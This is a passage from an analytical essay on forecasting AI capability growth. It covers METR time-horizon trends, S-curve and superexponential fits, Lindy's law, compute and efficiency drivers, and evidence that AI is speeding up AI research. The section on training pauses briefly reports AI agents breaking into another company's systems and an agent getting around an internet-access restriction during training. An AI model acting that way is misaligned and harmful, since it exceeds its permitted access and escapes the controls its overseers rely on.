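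Fitting the logarithm of the horizon suits these data better, because METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes, so it matters very little if a curve misses that model's estimate by 17 minutes. Giving recent models more weight is defensible for someone who cares only about the next two years, but it means fitting three parameters to about half a dozen informative points.

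The last row of the table, a model with two exponentials, is another reason not to read the table as a ranking. The model is nearly the same as METR's single exponential when the contribution of reasoning is close to zero, so it should fit at least as well. It scores far worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it, like the other two-part models, to success and failure on individual tasks and then scored it in minutes. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

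### Two S-curves multiplied together

The second model in the paper has more of an explanation behind it. Ge and colleagues think that the ability of base models grew exponentially with data and model size and then slowed as scaling became too expensive. Training models to reason step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, then supplied a second burst of growth. They write the time horizon as:

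h = γ1 × b × (1 + γ2 × r)

In this model, base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve, and reasoning ability is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, after which the model's forecast levels off while the exponential keeps rising.

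They also prove a theorem about a simpler case, a product of k S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, and α, the spacing between inflection points, is at least 2. Before time zero, f grows in proportion to e^(kx). Between the inflection points, it grows roughly as exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), so its percentage growth rate keeps falling. After the last inflection point, f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

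There is a shorter way to see the result. The percentage growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. An S-curve that has reached a fraction f of its ceiling grows at 1 − f times its initial rate. The growth rate of the whole product is therefore:

(1 − f1) + (1 − f2) + … + (1 − fk)

This sum starts at k and falls by about one each time a component matures. With two components, the doubling time becomes twice as long after the first matures, and growth stops after the second does.

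A product of this kind can therefore only slow down on a logarithmic plot, whereas METR's series appears to have sped up. The fitted model can speed up because reasoning enters it as 1 + γ2r, a factor that stays at 1 until reasoning is introduced and then rises. The theorem leaves that feature out, so it proves less about the fitted model than the abstract suggests. It also assumes a fixed number of components, which guarantees a plateau, but it cannot show whether researchers will find another technique as productive as reasoning. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question to experts in the field.

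The paper's stated aim is to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast, and it calls continued exponential growth plausible. It does show that how well a curve fits existing data cannot settle whether exponential growth will continue.

### What later models scored

METR measured Opus 4.5 in December 2025, before the paper came out, but the model is not among the paper's 15 models. It scored 289 minutes on the original tasks, while the S-curve would have predicted about 175. The interval around that score, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, includes 175, so this miss alone is weak evidence against the S-curve.

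Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with 719 minutes on the revised tasks. Comparing that with the S-curve requires adjusting for the new suite, which raised GPT-5's score by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Dividing by these factors gives between 464 and 648 minutes, two to three times the fitted ceiling. The score falls just under the ceiling, at about 206 minutes, only if METR's lowest re-estimate, 5 hours 20 minutes, is divided by the larger factor. METR's lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, measured in March 2026, makes the ceiling even harder to defend.

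Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the paper first in his "hall of fame" of trends that people wrongly expected to level off. He is right that the single S-curve missed, but so did the exponential with a seven-month doubling time. Extending that exponential from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives just under four hours for February 2026, about half or a third of what Opus 4.6 achieved after allowing for the change of tasks. The product of two S-curves gave similar forecasts for that month, so its miss is not evidence for or against a plateau after July.

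Ge and colleagues have since made a stronger claim. *Position*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, drops the question from the title and states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. Its abstract still puts the inflection point in the past, and now calls for stricter methods of evaluating AI forecasts. This episode supports that call.

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) added several S-curves together, one for each historical wave of AI, whereas Ge and colleagues multiplied them. They concluded that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would decline around 2035 to 2040 without a fundamental innovation. Their data, however, are cumulative counts of well-known AI systems and of research papers. Researchers could publish more or fewer papers without a matching change in how fast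 models improve.

### Curves tested on later data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used hindcasts to avoid scoring curves on the data they were fitted to. It fitted eight curves to data up to past dates and judged them mainly by their errors over the next six months. It did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. A straight line on these scales means steady exponential growth in hours.

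Three of the four measures have clearly accelerated since 2023 relative to a single straight line. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, fit those three best. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. A single line was the best fit for WeirdML, the fourth measure, though Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

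Epoch could not say whether the acceleration was a single step or is still going on. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted about as well as the pair of lines, and they imply very different futures. Epoch also did not test S-curves, since none of its eight candidates levels off at a ceiling, and it restricted several of them to bend only upwards. Its result counts against a slowdown by early 2026 but is not evidence for or against a later ceiling.

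*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian re-analysis of METR's results, reached a similar conclusion. A statistician who works with METR welcomed the re-analysis and agreed with its method of estimating 80% horizons.

### Doublings that get shorter

The best-known forecast of faster-than-exponential growth came from AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI systems become superintelligent in 2027. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic wrote the accompanying model of when AI would match the best human programmers while working much faster and more cheaply. In one of the model's two methods, each gave about 40% probability to an exponential and about 40% to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

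The times of successive doublings on that curve form a geometric series. If the first doubling takes T and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, adding up the series and solving for the horizon gives:

h(t) = h0 × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The bracket reaches zero when t equals T/α, and the horizon is then infinite. With the model's central values, T = 4.5 months and α = 10%, that happens after 45 months. The table compares this curve with one whose doubling time stays at 4.5 months.

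| Months | Growth at a constant doubling time | Growth with each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 times | 8 times |
| 24 | 40 times | 150 times |
| 36 | 256 times | 40,000 times |
| 44 | 880 times | 75 billion times |
| 45 | 1,024 times | Infinite |

The two curves are almost impossible to tell apart in the first year. After three years, an 80% horizon that started at 15 minutes would be 64 hours on the first curve and about five working years on the second.

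In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. He pointed out that the date when the curve reaches infinity depends only on T and α, not on how capable AI is at the start. The curve reaches one working month after about 28 months if it starts from 15 minutes, and after 45 months if it starts from 15 nanoseconds. The forecasters had treated the 10% as certain, although it is one of the most influential numbers in the model.

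titotal also found the forecasters' reasons for the curve weak. One was that going from one-month to two-month tasks may take less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. He doubted this, because a newcomer can often finish a short project with tutorials, while a year-long one needs experience. Another was that developers now release models sooner after training. But if developers held older models longer before release, true progress has been slower than the release dates suggest. The forecasters also mentioned that a fully general AI might have an infinite time horizon, but they were unsure whether any AI would ever reach it.

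The model added a speed-up to either curve to account for AI systems helping with AI research, so even the version labelled exponential grew faster than an exponential. When titotal ran this speed-up backwards in time, it implied that research was going 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated the gain from AI tools at 3% to 30%. He also showed that the median fast curve did not match METR's past measurements.

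Lifland read the critique before publication and accepted several of its points, though he disagreed with titotal about method. A revised version of the model treated the 10% as uncertain, and he agreed to remove the argument about release dates. He also accepted that a graph the team had circulated to illustrate the forecast did not represent the model's output. The group's December 2025 successor model still has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling gets. When one reader made every doubling equally hard, the model did not reach fully automated programming until 2042.

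On METR's original tasks, the time horizon took an average of 203 days to double between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and 172 days between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. If the change was gradual, each doubling was roughly 2.5% shorter than the last. On the revised tasks, the averages are 222 and 151 days, which would make each doubling roughly 6% shorter. With a current doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite in a little over six years if doublings kept shortening by 6%, and in 15 years at 2.5%, compared with less than four years at 10%. But if the doublings shortened only once, when developers began to train reasoning models, the data are no evidence that the horizon will become infinite.

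### Lindy's law

Alexander suggests Lindy's law to people who think they cannot model AI progress. Under this rule, a process that nobody understands will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the present trend from 2019, so it is seven years old in 2026, and he gives it a 22% chance of ending within another two years.

The figure follows from treating the present as a random moment in the life of the trend. The trend will end within two years only if it has already used up more than 7/9 of its life. If every fraction is equally likely, the probability is:

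1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or 22%

In general, a trend that has lasted *a* years has an *s*/(*a* + *s*) chance of ending within the next *s* years. The median remaining life is *a*, here seven years. The average is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance of extremely long survival. "Ending" means any change in the growth rate, so the 22% includes the possibility that progress speeds up.

The answer depends on when the trend began, and the essay itself calls the choice of 2019 rather arbitrary.

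| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of a change within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks began to advance quickly | 14 years | 13% | 26% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for the first GPT model | 9 years | 18% | 36% |
| 2019, start of METR's series | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| 2023, release of GPT-4 | 3 years | 40% | 63% |
| 2024, start of METR's fastest trend | 2 years | 50% | 71% |

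The present is also not a random moment in a trend's life, because people start asking how long a trend will last once it has become striking. Lindy's law is only meant for cases where we know nothing about a trend except its age. In 2004, processor speeds had been doubling steadily for 15 years, so the law would have implied a median of 15 more. Engineers who knew about leakage and heat could have made a much better forecast.

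Alexander uses the rule mainly against people who are sure that growth is about to stop, and it does show that they need a reason. It is nearly as strong an argument against confident extrapolation. Even if the trend is dated from 2019, it has only a 58% chance of keeping its pace for the five years that the 5,000-fold forecast requires. Forecasters also have to take the age and the growth rate from the same trend. The trend that began in 2019 is seven years old, but its doubling time is 196 days. The trend with an 89-day doubling time is only about two years old, so by the same rule it has an even chance of changing within the next two years.

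## What has driven the growth in AI capability

Lindy's law is suited to forecasters who know only how long a trend has lasted, but analysts know much more than that about AI. Since 2019, developers have spent more on training each year, used the money to buy more computing power, and found ways to get more capability from each computing operation. More recently, AI systems have begun to help with the research. How long capability keeps growing at this pace depends on how long these inputs can keep growing.

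### Compute, spending and efficiency

O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the training compute of frontier models doubles every 5.3 months, or grows 4.8 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown four to five times a year since 2010. Both figures are partly guesswork for recent models, because the leading companies no longer publish their training compute and analysts have to work it out from the number of chips and the length of the training run.

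Much of this growth came from higher spending. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. Dividing the 4.8-fold yearly growth in computing by 2.4 suggests that the amount of computing each dollar bought also doubled every year, but the two estimates cover different models, and the true gain was probably smaller.

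Total investment is still rising fast. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), describes a sharp rise in spending on data centres and the equipment inside them. Tom's Hardware (2026) puts the planned 2026 spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. The cost of the largest training runs has grown faster, by a factor of 2.4 a year, and can keep growing at that rate only if those runs take a growing share of total investment.

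The revenue that pays for all this has been growing faster each year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised eight times in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue has been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and their combined growth speeds up as the faster-growing company makes up more of the total, even if each company's rate stays constant. For example, if one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5 times a year while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1 times in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.4 in the third. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up its rate once it is the larger of the two.

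Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest input to measure. It improves when better architectures, training methods and data let developers get the same result with less compute. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.5 times or less to about 60 times. In 2024, Ho and colleagues at Epoch compared the losses of more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained models with and without the main inventions of those years. The estimate of about 60 times comes from Aaron Scher, who examined in 2025 how quickly the least compute used to build a model with a given benchmark score had fallen.

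| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute needed for a fixed loss on text | 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large models | Old and new methods, by experiment and extrapolation | 2.2 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | The same, at small scale | At most 1.5 times |
| Scher | Compute needed for a fixed benchmark score | Up to 60 times |

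These numbers measure different things. Later stages of training can raise benchmark scores a great deal without changing the loss on ordinary text. Scher's figure is also for matching results that others have already achieved. A developer doing this can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and so needs far less compute than the first developer did. Distillation helps much less in surpassing every existing model. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute, so no single yearly factor is right for models of every size.

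Except in such experiments, analysts measure efficiency as a residual, the progress left over after they subtract the effect of compute. Any error in the compute estimate therefore causes an error in the efficiency estimate.

Part of the recent speed-up may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of compute spending. If total compute grows 4.8-fold in a year and reinforcement learning's share rises from 1% to 10%, compute for reinforcement learning grows 48-fold. A second year like that would take the share to 100%, after which compute for reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total compute.

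### If compute slows down

A rough model shows how much depends on compute. Let the time horizon grow in proportion to the combined growth of compute and efficiency, all counted in doublings per year:

horizon growth = k × (compute growth + efficiency growth)

Compute has grown by a factor of 4.8 a year, which is 2.26 doublings, and efficiency by a factor of 3, which is 1.58 doublings. The 80% time horizon has doubled every 6.8 months, or 1.76 times a year. Dividing that by the combined doublings of compute and efficiency gives a k of about 0.46. If efficiency has really grown by a factor of 60 a year, k is about 0.22. The table shows the horizon's doubling time if compute growth slows, first with efficiency growing as before and then with efficiency growth slowing in step.

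| Growth of training compute | Efficiency still grows 3 times a year | Efficiency still grows 60 times a year | Efficiency slows in step with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 times a year | 6.8 months | 6.8 months | 6.8 months |
| 2.2 times a year (half as many doublings) | 9.6 months | 7.9 months | 13.6 months |
| None | 16.5 months | 9.4 months | Growth stops |

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) argues for the case in the last column. In its model, better algorithms depend on spending on compute, since researchers need chips to try out their ideas. Compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and the paper uses this and its model to derive that horizon growth must be proportional to compute growth. It also offers some experimental evidence, which it calls limited.

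Under OpenAI's own projection of its future compute, the model forecasts some milestones years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend does. For an 80% horizon of one month, the delay is seven years. Even a modest slowdown can cause a long delay when the target is many doublings away. The best 80% horizons in late 2025 were about half an hour, and a working month of 167 hours is 8.4 doublings above that. Those doublings would take almost five years at 6.8 months each, or nine and a half years at 13.6 months each.

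Whitfill and colleagues point out that their model assumes AI systems cannot speed up AI research enough to sustain growth without more compute.

### Power, chips, money and data

In 2024 Epoch estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by 2030, and that electricity and chip production were the tightest constraints. That is about 10,000 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. If compute grew 4.8 times a year from GPT-4's release, it would reach that level in early 2029. On these figures, the present rate could last about two more years before it hit one of these constraints.

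The power demand of the largest AI training runs has roughly doubled each year. The largest data centre in operation in Epoch's September 2026 ranking is xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. Four more doublings would take a one-gigawatt site to 16 gigawatts in 2030, about 3% of average electricity use in the United States. The country can generate that much, but new grid connections and gas turbines often take several years to obtain. Developers can also spread a run over several sites, though this makes it somewhat less efficient.

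**Chips.** The supply of chips already limits growth in computing to some degree. Carollo and colleagues report that prices have risen for direct inputs to data centres, such as memory chips, so part of the extra spending buys no extra computing. This limit eases as manufacturers build new factories.

Of the four limits, **money** depends most on AI's commercial success. If the four companies kept raising their investment by 77% a year, they would spend about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of current US GDP. Investors would pay for that only if they expected enormous revenue, and revenue would have to keep growing several-fold a year to justify the spending. A year of disappointing sales could immediately restrict investment.

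**Data.** Epoch researchers estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025. If training data grows as the square root of compute, as the Chinchilla results suggest it should, a developer starting from that amount would reach 300 trillion in about 2028. Developers may delay that date by training on text written by other models or by using reinforcement learning, which relies more on problems with checkable answers than on prose. Nobody has measured how far these methods can replace human text at the largest scale.

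METR, which saw confidential data from Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, found no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas would seriously slow progress over the following 12 months. It said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Growth in AI capability could sustain itself if better AI made AI research faster. Kurzweil inferred such a feedback loop from the growth it was supposed to explain, while METR tried to observe one directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency, headcounts and spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 people. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and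 Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the time horizon kept its usual relation to the index, a doubling time of seven months would shorten to less than four. METR's overall judgement was that the pace had doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

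The result depends partly on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the technical documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. Mowshowitz argues that the data from public models alone could still be read as a single step up with Claude Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these internal models, whose training ended between July and October.

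The acceleration is also much clearer at Anthropic than across the industry. On Epoch's public index, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The trend was 14 points a year, so a doubling would have meant 28. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. METR says Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. Other companies may also have stronger unreleased models, but no outsider has examined them as closely as Anthropic's.

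### How firm the attribution is

METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If that estimate is right and Anthropic's progress is now 1.9 times its old rate, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. AI assistance would then account for 0.72 of the 1.9, or a little under two fifths of Anthropic's current progress. The rest would come from whatever drove progress before, including the steady growth of compute.

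The public part of METR's argument that AI has helped speed up AI progress rests largely on ruling out other causes. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment, explains that METR would find a marked acceleration surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so some other input would have had to grow remarkably. METR checked the records of training compute and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. Staff had meanwhile started to use AI heavily, and their interviews and survey answers were consistent with a doubling of pace. However, METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. Anthropic credited human efforts for the gains it could identify behind Claude Mythos Preview.

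The survey answers add little evidence. In informal polls on Slack, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR called this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

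Randomised experiments would be a better way to measure how much AI speeds up work. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster on their own projects, but it had slowed them by 19%. METR (2026) then began a second trial, in which 57 developers submitted tasks in advance and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which skewed both who took part and which tasks they submitted. An AI company could in principle withhold AI from some of its research teams for a month, but those teams would work more slowly during that time.

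According to Naam, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much AI contributed. This conflicts with METR's finding less than it seems to. METR ruled out a faster build-up of *training* compute, but a company whose revenue grows tenfold a year can also hire more researchers and buy more chips for their experiments. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that algorithmic progress comes from spending on compute, extra experiments could raise capability without changing the trend in training compute. METR had data on headcount and research compute and still judged AI to be the larger cause, but outsiders can't repeat that analysis.

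Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic also declined to give the unredacted report to a British parliamentary committee, whose chair, Byrne (2026), asked again on 4 December for a confidential copy.

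Some critics point to motives. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, stresses that the report appeared just before Anthropic's stock-market launch and that METR has close ties to the industry. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. The article also mentions disagreements within METR's team. The benchmark acceleration is reasonably well supported for one company and one index. The 80% figure is an expert judgement based on evidence that almost nobody else has seen.

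Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion and have gradually risen. Its public risk report in August said that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the confidential version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. Brinsa adds that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that by early November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. McCandlish promised a separate report with the company's analysis.

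Other company statistics measure activity more than speed. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026 and "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. A company can also produce far more code without learning much faster.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

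A doubling of pace makes the line steeper, but it stays straight unless the speed-up keeps growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats each feedback loop as a chain of elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Whether the speed-up keeps growing depends on the product of the elasticities around the loop.

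Suppose that AI which is 10% better raises research output by 5%, and that 10% more research output makes AI 8% better. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, and their product p is 0.4. An initial improvement of 10% then leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, and the additions shrink towards a total of about 17%. In this simple version, the loop eventually multiplies growth from all other sources by:

1 / (1 − p)

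If p were above 1, each round would be larger than the last, and capability would keep accelerating without outside input. In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Cunningham and colleagues find that the loops are not yet strong enough for this, though they seem to be getting stronger.

METR's later figures are compatible with that. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate with AI, and 1.2 times without it, corresponds to a p of about 0.4. Even a threefold acceleration, with AI still responsible for 80% of it, gives a p of only a little over 0.5. But the loop takes time to have its full effect, so today's speed-up may understate p. The growth rate also becomes very sensitive to p as p rises, and going from 0.4 to 0.7 would double it again.

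Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that doubling the overall rate of progress requires a much larger effect on research, because AI assistance doesn't directly supply more chips or data. If compute and better methods used to contribute equally, and compute growth stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If research speed rises only with the square root of effort, because extra researchers share the same chips for their experiments, tripling it takes nine times the effort. This makes the doubling a more impressive feat of AI, but it also means the next doubling would need a far larger increase in research effort.

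It is unclear how much a shortage of chips would hold back automated researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used the records of four AI companies to estimate whether research labour can substitute for research compute. One version of its model found that it can, but the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, found that the two are complements, so a thousand AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them. In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation, modelled full automation of AI research as a contest between the feedback from AI improving AI and opposing forces, such as ideas becoming harder to find. Estimates differ on which would win.

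Cunningham and colleagues note that AI might get better at the narrow tasks developers optimise for without improving equally at broader, economically valuable work. METR warns that the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and may therefore exaggerate the acceleration, although it has at times also understated growth in real-world effects. Naam found that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's everyday research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's benchmark predicted.

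### Inputs that people can switch off

In the summer of 2026, companies' own decisions interrupted AI training before shortages of power or money did. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic also suspended some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

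Such pauses have little effect on a growth curve. With a seven-month doubling time, a two-week pause leaves the time horizon less than 5% lower than it would otherwise have been, a difference far too small for METR's measurements to detect. A six-month pause would leave it 45% lower, and if growth then resumed at the old rate, the curve would stay six months behind. The frontier as a whole would fall less far behind unless the other companies paused too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down together, and President Trump rejected the idea. Either policy would change the inputs, which a line fitted to release dates does not take into account.

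### Measured, inferred and assumed

Spending is the best-measured driver because the large companies publish accounts. Training compute is the next best measured, though estimates have become less accurate as developers disclose less. Algorithmic efficiency and AI's contribution to research are both inferred. Analysts estimate algorithmic efficiency mostly as the progress left over after accounting for compute. The estimate of AI's contribution to research comes from a single company and rests largely on redacted evidence.

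People who extrapolate far ahead usually assume, without stating it, that all of these inputs will keep growing. That requires investors to keep paying, power stations and chip factories to be built on time, and nobody to order a long halt. Feedback could make up for a slowdown in the other inputs if it keeps strengthening, but so far the evidence for it covers about a year, during which spending was also growing fast.

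## How forecasts from AI trends have fared and how to test one

Several forecasts based on AI trends are now old enough to compare with what happened. The leading models that METR tested after March 2025 beat its trend line, and most experts underestimated progress on benchmarks, but the AI 2027 scenario overestimated progress in 2025.

### METR's line and later models

When METR published its first estimate of a seven-month doubling time in March 2025, the strongest model it had tested was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% time horizon of about an hour. The table projects that horizon forward, doubling it every seven months. Where METR tested a model on both its original and its revised tasks, the last column gives both results.

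| Model | Date | Seven-month line | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.3 and 3.6 hours |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 and 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 3.6 hours | At least 16 hours |

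Statistical error in the original trend doesn't explain the gap. Kwa and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time, and even 166 days would put Opus 4.6 at only 4.2 hours. Their alternative trend, fitted to models from 2024 onwards, came closer, with a doubling time of 143 days. It gives 5.3 hours for Opus 4.6, the same as METR's lowest re-estimate. But Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in this trend because it included only seven frontier models.

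The 80% horizon stayed closer to the trend line for longer than the 50% horizon did. Doubling every seven months from about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives 46 minutes for February 2026, and Opus 4.6 scored 63 minutes. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* took this as a sign that noise had raised the recent 50% figures, and one reported that some METR staff thought so too. Mythos Preview then reached about four hours at 80%, more than four times the value on the trend line.

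METR estimates that Mythos Preview has a 50% time horizon of between 8.5 and 55 hours. METR's tests are reliable only up to 16 hours, and if horizons had kept doubling every seven months, they would not have reached that limit until about June 2027. AI models therefore reached it about 15 months earlier than the trend predicted. METR will need longer tasks to check the forecast that horizons will reach a month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

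### AI 2027 and its revisions

The April 2025 scenario AI 2027 included numerical predictions for the rest of that year. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's authors, compared these predictions with what happened. They expressed the results as a pace, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast.

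| Quantity | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Pace of the 80% time horizon | 1 | 1.04 or 0.66 |

The time horizon forecast has two grades because a graph the group had shared contained an error. Actual progress matched a central trajectory from the underlying model but was a third slower than the curve on the graph.

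Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Weighting all 15 predictions equally raises the mean to 75% and the median to 84%, but they preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 concern compute. In July 2026, they added a note that newer data suggested about 75%. Like Kurzweil's review of his own predictions, this is a self-assessment, though they chose the less flattering average.

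The scenario's later forecasts are much harder to meet. Its central trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. The nearest available figure is about nine hours, which Naam extrapolated from benchmark scores for OpenAI's best model in October. That is almost four doublings short of the forecast.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts repeatedly. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, after the group shortened its assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months.

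In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double, so a rise in uplift from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling.

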